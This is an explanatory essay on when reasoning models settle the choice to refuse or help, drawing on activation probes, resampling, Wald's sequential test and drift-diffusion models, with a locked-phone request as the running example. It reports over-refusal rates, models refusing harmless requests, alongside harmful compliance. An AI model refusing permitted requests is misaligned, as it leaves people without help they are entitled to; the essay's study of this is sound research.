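# When a Reasoning Model Should Decide to Refuse: Refusal Timing as Sequential Decision Making

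## Refusal, reasoning and the cost of deciding too soon or too late

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, and aim to have them refuse to help someone stalk a neighbour but answer nearly everything else. Refusal timing is the question of when, during a reply, the choice between refusing and helping is settled. The question barely arises for a plain chat model, because its reply starts at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. It may produce thousands of words of reasoning first, and the choice could be settled anywhere among them.

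The request "How do I get into a locked phone?" shows why the timing might matter. Someone who has forgotten their own passcode should get a full answer. An executor who needs the photographs on a dead parent's phone probably should too, though that answer involves paperwork. Someone who wants to read a partner's messages while the partner sleeps should get no help. All three may ask the same question, and each may give all, some or none of the context.

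### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text used for the next step. The model cannot remove a token and can only contradict it with later ones. Because the draw is random, the same request can end in a refusal on one run and in help on the next. Saying that a model has "decided" to refuse is shorthand for saying that nearly all of its probable continuations from that point end in refusal.

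A chat model without reasoning begins its visible reply right after the request, with something like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) therefore places such a model's decision to refuse or comply at the boundary between request and reply. A reasoning model inserts a chain of thought at that boundary. This is intermediate text, marked off by special markers, that the model generates token by token, as it does the answer.

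That leaves three points at which the model could decide whether to refuse. It could decide before the chain of thought begins, in which case the request alone settles the outcome and the reasoning doesn't change it. It could decide during the chain, say at the sentence where it notes that the phone seems to belong to somebody else. Or it could decide when it switches to the final answer, where it might refuse after writing three paragraphs about how to help.

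### Two errors, and the cost of delay

Harmful compliance means helping with a request that the model should have refused, like the one from the person with the sleeping partner. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered, like the one from the owner with the forgotten passcode. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured these errors in 21 models as separate rates, P(refusal | harmless request) and P(unsafe reply | harmful request), and found the rates almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to 0.30% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe replies to 29.71%. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures (40.70% and 11.70%), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%).

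So a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is safe. But the correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off, because it compares different models, some of which tell the two kinds of request apart better than others. For one model with a fixed ability to tell them apart, more caution still means turning away more owners who have forgotten their passcodes.

A helpful reply to a suspicious request can be correct. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. If someone asks how to unlock a phone, pointing them to the manufacturer's official recovery process, which requires proof of ownership, would be safe compliance whoever is asking.

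Thinking for longer might reduce both errors, but it takes more computation and time. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a mid-sized reasoning model averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens per response on ten hard mathematics problems. Much of this text may be unnecessary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped the reasoning once a detector trained on the model's internal state predicted the answer with high confidence. This saved 80% of the tokens on a quiz that mostly tests recall and 30% on graduate-level science questions, at similar accuracy. Stopping early may not save as much when a model is deciding whether to refuse.

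Delay can also make an answer worse. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model quiz questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, followed by longer and longer openings of those chains. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the openings got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. A mistaken assumption early in a chain can evidently have more influence on the answer as the chain continues. With the phone request, that assumption could be a guess about who owns the phone.

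### Reading activations with a probe

To find out when a decision forms, researchers look inside the model as well as at its text. As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for that token, and these numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the request is harmful, from a weighted sum of them:

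p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples without changing the model.

Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and training yields w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The request about the sleeping partner's phone produces activations (1.5, 0.5), so the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. The request about the forgotten passcode produces (0.5, 1.0), so the sum is −1 and p is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the request about the partner's phone and passes the one about the user's own phone.

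Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best performed about as well as a separate language model doing the same job and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. However, probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, so they may also do poorly on chains of thought that run to thousands of tokens.

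The usual score for a probe is the AUROC. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defines it as the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC measures only the ranking, not where to put the threshold. It also ignores how rare harmful requests are. If one request in 100 is harmful, a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises more than five false alarms for every true one.

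A property is decodable when a probe predicts it clearly better than chance on examples held out from training. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a probe reading the last token of harmful requests sorted them into ten categories of harm with an average AUROC of 0.937. The same procedure with shuffled labels gave 0.497, which rules out a probe that merely memorised its training data. But the probe already reached 0.903 at the network's first block, before most of the computation, so much of the signal probably comes from the words in the requests.

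A probe can also decode information that the model never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as the method's main limitation, because a probe finds only a correlation between activations and a property, and the model may not use that property in its predictions. Results also depend on where in the text the probe reads. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can either act or abstain, and used a probe to predict the coming decision. The probe's AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, no better than a baseline that used the text alone, but rose to 0.976 at the end. By then the model has written out its explanation, so the probe may be picking up the content of that explanation.

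### Resampling the rest of the chain

In resampling, the researcher keeps the text up to some point, lets the model generate the rest many times, and counts the outcomes. This needs no access to activations. The figures below for the phone request are invented, and each row keeps one more sentence of the chain of thought than the row before it.

| Text kept | Refusals in 10 regenerations |
|---|---|
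| The request alone | 4 |
| "The user wants to get into a locked phone." | 4 |
| "They do not say whose phone it is." | 7 |
| "Most people who ask this have forgotten their own passcode." | 1 |
| "I can describe the maker's official recovery process." | 0 |
| "That process checks ownership anyway." | 0 |

The sentence about forgotten passcodes has most of the effect on whether the model refuses, and commitment comes one sentence later. Commitment is the point in the text after which regenerating the rest no longer changes whether the model refuses.

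Bogdan and colleagues, who worked on mathematics, used 100 regenerations per sentence and treated an answer as settled once more than 98% of them agreed. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted the method to refusal with ten per sentence, which is enough to show a large swing but too few to determine exactly when the model commits. A model that would still refuse a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of showing no refusals in ten tries.

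They also used a coarser test that compares whole chains of thought. Suppose a request has produced two chains, and every answer generated from one is a refusal (score 0) while every answer from the other is full help (score 1). The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the scores and 0 within each chain, so the outcome depends on which chain the model happened to write. Finding no gap between the two standard deviations is less conclusive, because a model may decide during the chain and decide the same way every time.

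Forced answering, which takes less compute than resampling, cuts the chain off and makes the model answer immediately. The two methods can differ on when the outcome is settled. If a model's reasoning always reaches the question of whose phone it is, and the model always refuses after that, it will refuse every time it is left to continue from its opening sentence, yet it may help if forced to answer there. In that case, resampling places the point where the outcome is settled at the opening sentence, while forced answering places it at the question about ownership. Bogdan and colleagues preferred resampling for this reason.

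### Four events that need not coincide

These tools make it possible to distinguish four events that the phrase "the model decided to refuse" conflates. Harmfulness becomes decodable when a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An intention to refuse becomes decodable when a probe can predict a refusal from the model's activations. Commitment is the point at which the outcome becomes fixed. The fourth event is the statement of the decision, either in the chain of thought ("I should decline this") or in the final answer.

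Models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. The experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* altered activations along a direction for each. Pushing along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals directly, without reversing the model's internal classification of the request. A model may therefore not refuse the phone request even if a probe flags it as harmful.

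Signs of harmfulness and refusal can also appear at different times. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied six Qwen reasoning models and could decode harmfulness at every point they sampled, though less well in the middle of the chain than at its edges. For refusal, they measured how much more each layer's computation shifts the balance from compliant words towards refusing ones for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The effect of the layers' MLP blocks, one of the two main kinds of component in these networks, was weak at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. It then jumped to a median of 16.76, on a log-odds scale, just before the first word of the answer.

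These models could plan to refuse earlier than this measure shows, because it concerns the next word, and halfway through a chain of thought the next word is seldom an apology, even when the answer will be a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a probe trained specifically on refusal and reports a readable refusal score during the reasoning. It also reports that in poorly aligned models the score drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, so even a readable intention to refuse may not lead to a refusal.

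A model's outcome can be fixed long before the model states it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. The models typically went from no confident answer to their final one within a single sentence, on average near the middle of the chain. One Gemma model often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. The text that followed contained a lot of hedging and rechecking but had almost no effect on the answer. None of these problems involved refusal, and the sample included only chains in which the reasoning had clearly helped.

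A model may also write that it should refuse before it has committed to either refusing or complying, and then reason its way to complying. For a flagrantly harmful request, the outcome may be fixed before the chain of thought begins.

Which order is best is a separate question. A model that commits in its first sentence answers quickly, and its later text can't argue it out of a correct decision, but it also can't correct a wrong first reading of the phone request. A model that keeps updating might notice the sleeping partner, mentioned in passing at the end of a long message, but each extra sentence takes more computation and could lead it to the wrong decision. It needs a stopping rule, which determines after each piece of evidence whether to decide now or continue. Statisticians have studied such rules since Abraham Wald's work on factory inspection in the 1940s. A factory inspector learns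 something new from each item, whereas a reasoning model that keeps thinking about a locked phone gets no further facts about the person asking, only more of its own text about the same request. Does that text count as evidence, and if so, how much should a model gather before it commits?

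## Factory inspection and Wald's sequential test

Factory inspectors had to decide how much evidence was enough long before language models existed. An inspector usually can't test every part in a batch, so they test a sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. The encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* describes a scheme that Dodge and Romig worked on from 1929 as an important precursor of the modern theory. Under their scheme, an inspector took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Bartky extended the idea to many stages in 1943. By then Abraham Wald was working on the general case, in which the inspector decides after each item whether to stop or keep sampling.

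### A complaint about wasted ammunition

Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group, which did war work at Columbia University. W. Allen Wallis directed its research, and the economist Milton Friedman was a member. The problem came from the Navy, which wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. QuantEcon's lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's account. The standard method was to fix the number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000. The Navy would then prefer the first design if it won more than 53% of them and the second if the first won fewer than 47%. Captain Garret L. Schuyler complained to Wallis that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred or a few thousand rounds that the new design was obviously worse, or obviously better than anyone had hoped.

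Wallis and Friedman made some progress, then decided they needed a better mathematician. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes a 1950 letter in which Wallis described Wald's response. Wald was unenthusiastic when they met. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical, but he suspected sequential tests would be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that such tests existed and were more powerful, and that he could tell Wallis and Friedman how to make them. He published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and in a book two years later.

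### A running total of evidence

After each item, Wald's inspector accepts the batch, rejects it or tests another item. A model reasoning about a request has the same choices if, after each sentence, it can comply, refuse or write another sentence. Wald's test requires two hypotheses precise enough to give the probability of each piece of evidence. Here, H₀ is that the request is benign, and H₁ is that it is harmful.

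Suppose that a detector reads each sentence of the chain of thought and marks whether it contains a "concern" cue, such as a remark that the phone seems to belong to somebody else. The cue appears with probability 0.6 per sentence if the request is harmful and 0.2 if it is benign. (These rates are invented.) The log-likelihood ratio of a sentence is the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under H₁ than under H₀:

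- with the cue, z = ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- without the cue, z = ln(0.4/0.8) = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69

A sentence with the cue is stronger evidence of harm than a sentence without it is of innocence. If the sentences are independent of each other given the hypothesis, their probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. After n sentences the total is

Sₙ = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ.

In the sequential probability ratio test, the model refuses as soon as Sₙ reaches an upper decision bound a, complies as soon as Sₙ falls to a lower decision bound b, and otherwise continues.

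### Setting the bounds

The bounds depend on how often the developer will tolerate each error. Let α be the over-refusal rate and β the harmful compliance rate.

Take any sequence of cues that ends in a refusal. When it ends, Sₙ is at least a, so the sequence is at least eᵃ times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. That holds for every sequence that ends in a refusal, so it also holds for their sum:

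P(refuse | harmful) ≥ eᵃ · P(refuse | benign), or 1 − β ≥ eᵃα.

The same argument for sequences that end in compliance gives β ≤ eᵇ(1 − α). If the total always landed exactly on a bound, both inequalities would be equalities, and solving them gives Wald's approximations:

a ≈ ln((1 − β)/α) and b ≈ ln(β/(1 − α)).

If the developer accepts 1% over-refusal and 5% harmful compliance, the upper bound is ln(0.95/0.01) ≈ 4.55 and the lower bound is ln(0.05/0.99) ≈ −2.99. The upper bound is further from zero because this developer tolerates less over-refusal than harmful compliance. Swapping the two rates would give bounds of 2.99 and −4.55, and the model would need less evidence to refuse than to comply.

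Here is one possible run on a harmful request.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern cue? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Running total | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 2.60 | 1.91 | 3.01 | 4.11 | 5.21 |

The model refuses after the eighth sentence. No run can end before the fifth sentence, because four cues in a row raise the total only to 4.39 and four sentences without a cue lower it only to −2.77.

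The total in the table ends at 5.21, well past the bound of 4.55. Statisticians call the excess overshoot, and Wald's approximations ignore it. It disappears if evidence arrives continuously instead of in steps, as in the drift-diffusion model. Overshoot does little harm to accuracy, because the inequalities above keep over-refusal below 1.06% and harmful compliance below 5.06% in this example, whatever the size of the overshoot. But Wald pointed out that the test may take more observations than it needs. In one QuantEcon simulation, the target error rates were 5% and 10%, and the actual ones were 1.2% and 2.2%. Each observation was so informative that the test needed only 1.59 on average, so the total often jumped far past the bound.

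### Expected length

The number of sentences, N, varies from run to run, but its average follows from a result known as Wald's identity:

E[S_N] = E[N] · E[z].

In words, the average total at the end equals the average number of sentences times the average evidence per sentence. This would be obvious if N were fixed, but here the evidence determines when the chain stops. The proof in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, uses the fact that the earlier sentences alone determine whether the chain reaches sentence j. Sentence j, if the model writes it, therefore contributes E[z] on average, and adding up these contributions gives the identity.

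The average evidence per sentence is the drift. For a harmful request it is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.38, and for a benign one it is 0.2 × 1.10 − 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ −0.33. Ignoring overshoot, a harmful request ends at 4.55 in 95% of runs and at −2.99 in the other 5%, so

E[N | harmful] ≈ (0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99)/0.382 ≈ 10.9 sentences.

A benign request ends at −2.99 in 99% of runs, so

E[N | benign] ≈ (0.01 × 4.55 − 0.99 × 2.99)/(−0.335) ≈ 8.7 sentences.

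The alternative is a test of fixed length, which reads a set number of sentences, counts the cues and then decides. The usual normal approximation for the length it needs is

n ≈ [(2.33 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 1.64 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.2)]² ≈ 19,

where 2.33 and 1.64 are the standard normal values for error rates of 1% and 5%. An exact binomial calculation gives 23. So the sequential test needs about 11 sentences for a harmful request and 9 for a benign one, where the fixed test needs about 19 for either. Overshoot narrows the gap without closing it. One sentence can carry the total at most 1.10 past the upper bound or 0.69 past the lower one, so by Wald's identity the true averages can't exceed 15 and 11.

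These are averages, and a single run can be much longer than 19 sentences. The test has no maximum length, although the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length. If a developer caps the chain of thought and forces a decision at the cap, the error guarantees no longer hold exactly.

### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test whose two error rates are no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whether H₀ or H₁ is true. This includes tests whose bounds move closer together as the chain gets longer. The MIT notes call the result "unexpectedly strong". A test with the same error rates can't save sentences on harmful requests, even by using more on benign ones.

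Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* puts the saving over a fixed-length test at 50% or more in many cases. In the refusal example, the saving is roughly 42% for harmful requests and 54% for benign ones, before accounting for overshoot.

The theorem has two assumptions that matter for refusal. The first is that both hypotheses are simple, meaning that every harmful request must produce the cue at a rate of exactly 0.6 and every benign one at exactly 0.2. Real requests vary much more. The executor asking about a dead parent's phone might produce a cue in 39% of sentences, a rate at which the drift is almost exactly zero and the total moves up and down between the bounds with no steady direction. The average length is then about the product of the distances to the two bounds divided by the average squared step, or 4.55 × 2.99/0.76 ≈ 18 sentences, and overshoot adds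 to that, so almost none of the saving remains. Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that in such intermediate cases the sequential test can even take longer on average than the fixed one. A model that follows Wald's rule will therefore think longest about requests that fit neither hypothesis. Those may be the right requests to spend time on, but the theorem does not guarantee that the time is spent efficiently.

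The second assumption is that the observations are independent and identically distributed. Without it, the error bounds still hold if we compute the likelihood ratio from the true joint probability of the whole sequence, but the formulas for expected length don't. The sentences in a chain of thought depend on each other, so adding up the evidence from each sentence separately, as in the table, is wrong.

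### Base rates and the costs of error

The analysis so far does not account for how common harmful requests are. The rarer they are, the larger the share of refusals that are false alarms, as with a probe. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that meets both error targets still refuses more than ten benign requests for every harmful one.

The Bayesian version of the test takes the base rate into account. Write P for the current probability that the request is harmful. By Bayes' rule,

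ln(P/(1 − P)) = ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) + Sₙ,

where P₀ is the base rate. The evidence adds up exactly as before, but the total now starts from the log-odds of the base rate instead of from zero. For 1 in 1,000 the starting point is ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −6.9. To reach even odds from there, the model would need a concern cue in each of its first seven sentences.

Even odds is the right place to refuse only if the two errors are equally bad. Let c_over be the cost of an over-refusal and c_harm the cost of harmful compliance. If the model must decide now, refusing has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c_over and complying has an expected cost of P × c_harm. Refusing is cheaper when

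P > c_over/(c_over + c_harm).

Suppose that helping someone read a sleeping partner's messages is 99 times as bad as turning away an owner who has forgotten a passcode. The model should then refuse once P exceeds 1%, which is −4.6 on the log-odds scale. Starting from −6.9, it needs 2.3 units of evidence, which three cues in a row would supply. If the two errors were equally bad, it would need 6.9. The upper bound of 4.55 from the earlier example corresponds to a P of about 8.7% at this base rate, so refusing there makes sense only if harmful compliance is more than about ten times as bad as over-refusal. A developer who picks the error rates α and β is therefore also making assumptions, perhaps without noticing, about the base rate and how bad each error is.

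This rule determines which way to decide once the model stops. When to stop also depends on the cost of thinking. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the general problem, in which one can stop and act or pay for more information. They gave explicit solutions for two actions, random sampling and a cost proportional to the number of observations, which is Wald's setting. If each further sentence costs c, the lowest expected cost from the current position, J(P), satisfies

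J(P) = min{ P × c_harm, (1 − P) × c_over, c + E[J(P′)] }.

The three terms are the expected costs of complying, refusing and continuing, and P′ is the probability after the next sentence. The best policy is to continue only while the probability is between two thresholds, one on either side of c_over/(c_over + c_harm). These thresholds do not change as the chain gets longer. They become the bounds of a sequential probability ratio test when converted back to log-likelihood ratios. Wald and Wolfowitz used this connection to prove their theorem.

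QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* numerically solves an example with a prior probability of 50%, a penalty of 25 for either error and a penalty of 1.25 for each observation. Applied to refusal, the best policy is to comply when P falls to 0.256 and refuse when it reaches 0.794. Doubling the penalty for harmful compliance moves the thresholds to 0.116 and 0.774, so the policy becomes much slower to comply and only slightly quicker to refuse. Harmful compliance falls from 9.5% to 3.5%, and over-refusal rises from 17.6% to 21.4%. If the penalty for each observation doubles instead, the thresholds move closer together and the average number of observations drops from 3.34 to 1.49. Above a penalty of about 4.24 per observation, the best policy is to decide immediately from the prior, because even one more check isn't worth its penalty.

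### Counting independent answers

Wald's assumptions nearly hold in one current use of language models, a technique called self-consistency. Developers ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, which often improves accuracy. Each answer comes from a separate run on the same prompt, so the answers are independent draws from one distribution. Forty runs is common, but most of them are unnecessary for an easy question.

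*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop asking a model the same question. It tests whether the two most frequent answers so far are equally likely (H₀, where the leader's probability is 0.5) or the leader is slightly more likely (H₁, where it is 0.5001). The table compares the results with those from 40 runs per question on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and school arithmetic (GSM8K).

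| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, 40 runs | Accuracy, sequential test | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, o3-mini (low effort) | 70.0% | 80.0% | 63.9% |
| AIME24, o3-mini (medium effort) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| AIME24, o3-mini (high effort) | 96.7% | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3-mini (low effort) | 68.2% | 66.7% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 93.5% | 88.6% |

The savings are large, and accuracy barely changes except in the first row. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten points is three problems. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the test continuing past 40 runs, up to 256, when the answers disagree.

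But their settings are far from the textbook ones. They allowed a β of about 0.95, which leaves almost no protection against missing a genuine leader. They reasoned that when no answer dominates, the leading one is often wrong anyway, so further runs are worth little. With those settings, Wald's formula puts the upper bound at a lead of three answers. The savings are therefore stronger evidence that a short, simple stopping rule works well on these benchmarks than that Wald's error guarantees hold.

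*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) added a prior, estimated from past questions, on how concentrated a model's answers tend to be. Its rule stops sampling once the leading answer is probably the model's most common one. When only two answers are possible, such as refusing and complying, the rule reduces to Wald's test and depends only on the lead, which is how many more times one answer has appeared than the other. If a model gives its usual verdict in 70% of runs, a lead of four is enough to identify that verdict with 95% confidence. At 60%, the required lead is eight.

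In a simulation with eight possible answers and known frequencies, the rule needed an average of 18.1 runs to reach 99% confidence, compared with 44.1 for a standard method that uses no prior. The reduction was smaller on real questions, where the rule had to estimate the frequencies from other questions. On a commonsense quiz, also at 99% confidence, it lowered the average number of runs from 8.0 to 6.2 for Qwen-2.5-72B, from 7.6 to 5.1 for GPT-4o mini and from 12.0 to 9.1 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the standard method's in each case. Huang and colleagues drew these runs at random from 40 stored answers per question, so the runs were independent by design.

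At 95% confidence, the rule stopped after a single answer for two of the three models. Those models had nearly always given the same answer each time on past questions, so one answer was enough to pass the threshold. Similarly, a strong base rate can leave a model little reason to deliberate over whether to refuse an ordinary request.

This kind of sampling identifies the answer a model usually gives, which may be wrong. On the commonsense quiz, the most common answer was correct 87.6% of the time, and the correct answer was among the two most common 93.3% of the time. If a model misreads the request about the locked phone in most of its runs, the majority verdict will be wrong, and more runs will only make that verdict look more certain.

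## Judging moving dots and the drift-diffusion model

Wald's inspector follows a rule that a statistician worked out in advance. People and monkeys seem to follow a similar rule, without being taught it, when they make quick judgments about what they see. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how long these judgments take.

In the standard experiment, the viewer watches a patch of flickering dots on a screen. Some of the dots move together, either left or right, while the rest reappear at random places. The viewer has to report which way the dots that move together are going. Monkeys answer by moving their eyes to one of two targets, as in Shadlen and Newsome (1996), while people may press a key or move a handle. The experimenter varies the difficulty by changing the coherence, which is the percentage of dots that move together. The direction is easy to see at 51.2% coherence. At 0%,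 there is no right answer, and the experimenter rewards half the trials at random.

In one version of the task, viewers answer whenever they are ready, so each trial yields both a choice and a response time. *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy* summarises the usual pattern, in which stronger motion makes answers faster and more accurate, while instructions to be careful make them slower and more accurate. Typically, most answers come fairly quickly, with a long tail of much slower ones.

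In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed a model of memory retrieval, now called the drift-diffusion model, that can explain choices and response times together. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, connect it both to Wald's sequential analysis and to brain recordings. Many of those recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the monkey's brain involved in directing the eyes. Neurons there fire faster as evidence mounts for the target they respond to. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, note that just before the eyes move, the firing rate reaches about the same level whether the motion was weak or strong. One would expect this if the monkey answers when the evidence reaches a bound.

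### From Wald's test to a continuous path

The model tracks one number, x, which is the evidence gathered so far. Positive values favour right and negative values favour left. It starts at zero and changes according to

dx = A dt + c dW.

Over a short time dt, x changes by A dt plus a random amount with mean 0 and variance c² dt. A is the drift and c is the size of the noise. The viewer answers "right" if x reaches z and "left" if it reaches −z.

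With A = c = 1 and steps of 0.01 seconds, each step adds a drift of 0.01 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In any single step, the noise is usually much larger than the drift. But the total drift grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of the total noise grows only with the square root of time, so the drift eventually dominates.

This is Wald's test with very small, very frequent observations. Suppose the viewer takes an observation y every dt seconds. It has variance c² dt, and its mean is A dt if the dots move right and −A dt if they move left. For normally distributed observations, the log-likelihood ratio is

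[(y + A dt)² − (y − A dt)²] / (2c² dt) = 2Ay/c².

Wald's running total is therefore just x multiplied by 2A/c², and bounds of ±z on x are bounds of ±2Az/c² on the total. As dt shrinks, the path becomes continuous and lands exactly on the bound, so Wald's approximations become exact. If both directions have the same error rate, ER, his formula for the upper bound gives 2Az/c² = ln((1 − ER)/ER), or

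ER = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²)).

The mean decision time, DT, follows from Wald's identity. When the dots move right, x ends at z with probability 1 − ER and at −z with probability ER, so its average final value is z(1 − 2ER). That must equal the drift times the average time, which gives

DT = (z/A) tanh(Az/c²).

The measured response time is longer, because it includes the time needed to see the dots and to make the movement.

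### Speed against accuracy

Shadlen and Gold (2004) write in *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* that a quick decision can miss important signals and a slow one may waste time. The table shows how the bound controls this tradeoff when A = c = 1. The last column assumes two seconds between one decision and the start of the next trial.

| Bound z | Error rate | Mean decision time (seconds) | Correct answers per second |
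|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.23 | 0.328 |
| 0.65 | 21.4% | 0.37 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 0.319 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.99 | 0.200 |

Raising z from 1 to 2 cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8% and lengthens the average decision from 0.76 to 1.93 seconds. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds about another second but removes only 1.6 percentage points of error, because few errors remain at z = 2.

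Doubling the drift while leaving the bound at 1 also cuts errors to 1.8%, but it shortens the average decision to 0.48 seconds. We therefore need both accuracy and timing to tell whether a viewer sees better or is just more cautious. Likewise, if a new version of a model makes fewer mistakes about when to refuse requests about locked phones, it may have become better at telling requests apart, or it may just think for longer.

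Experimenters can also cut the viewer off at a set time and demand an answer, much as researchers do when they force a model to answer partway through its chain of thought. The viewer's best strategy is then to answer by the sign of x. The error rate at time T is Φ(−A√T/c), where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below v. With A = c = 1, the error rate falls to 11.9% at 1.39 seconds and to 1.8% at 4.40 seconds. Viewers who choose when to answer reach the same error rates in 0.76 and 1.93 seconds on average, because they can stop early on trials where the evidence happens to be clear.

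### The bound that earns the most

Which bound is best depends on what the viewer is trying to achieve. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, study the reward rate, meaning correct answers per unit of time:

RR = (1 − ER)/(DT + T₀ + D + ER × Dₚ).

T₀ is the time spent on seeing and moving, D is the wait before the next trial, and Dₚ is an extra wait after an error. Low bounds produce too many errors and high ones take too long, so there is a single best bound in between. It satisfies

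exp(2Az/c²) − 1 = (2A²/c²)(D + Dₚ + T₀ − z/A).

With A = c = 1 and a total delay of two seconds, the bound z that earns the viewer the most is about 0.65, which gives an error rate of about 21%. With a ten-second delay, the best z rises to about 1.45 and the error rate falls to about 5%. A mistake wastes more time when the delay is longer, so it is worth taking more care on each trial.

The best bound also depends on the drift and is highest at intermediate difficulty. The viewer should guess at once if the dots carry no information, and even a low bound gives accurate choices when the motion is very strong.

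People don't always maximise reward. In experiments by Maddox and Bohil, which Bogacz and colleagues discuss, participants gave accuracy more weight than the payoffs justified, even when told to maximise their reward. Reward rate would also be a poor target for refusal, since it treats an error as only a missed reward and lost time. A developer wouldn't accept a model that misjudged a fifth of difficult requests in order to reach other users sooner. A weighted sum of error and delay fits refusal better, as in the Bayesian version of Wald's test. People may be fairly good at minimising such a sum. In an experiment that Busemeyer and Rapoport designed around the costs of error and delay, participants chose bounds close to the best ones.

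### When the bound should fall

So far every trial has had the same drift. But in most experiments the coherence changes from trial to trial, and the viewer doesn't know it in advance. Requests to a language model also vary in difficulty.

This changes what a given amount of evidence means. Suppose half the trials have a drift of 2 and half a drift of 0.2, with c = 1 and both directions equally likely. If x reaches 1 after a quarter of a second, the answer "right" has an 86% chance of being correct. If x reaches 1 only after two seconds, the chance is 62%, because the trial is probably a hard one. On an easy trial, x would almost certainly have reached 1 sooner. Waiting longer on a hard trial adds little, so the best policy is to accept less evidence as time passes, which means the bound should fall.

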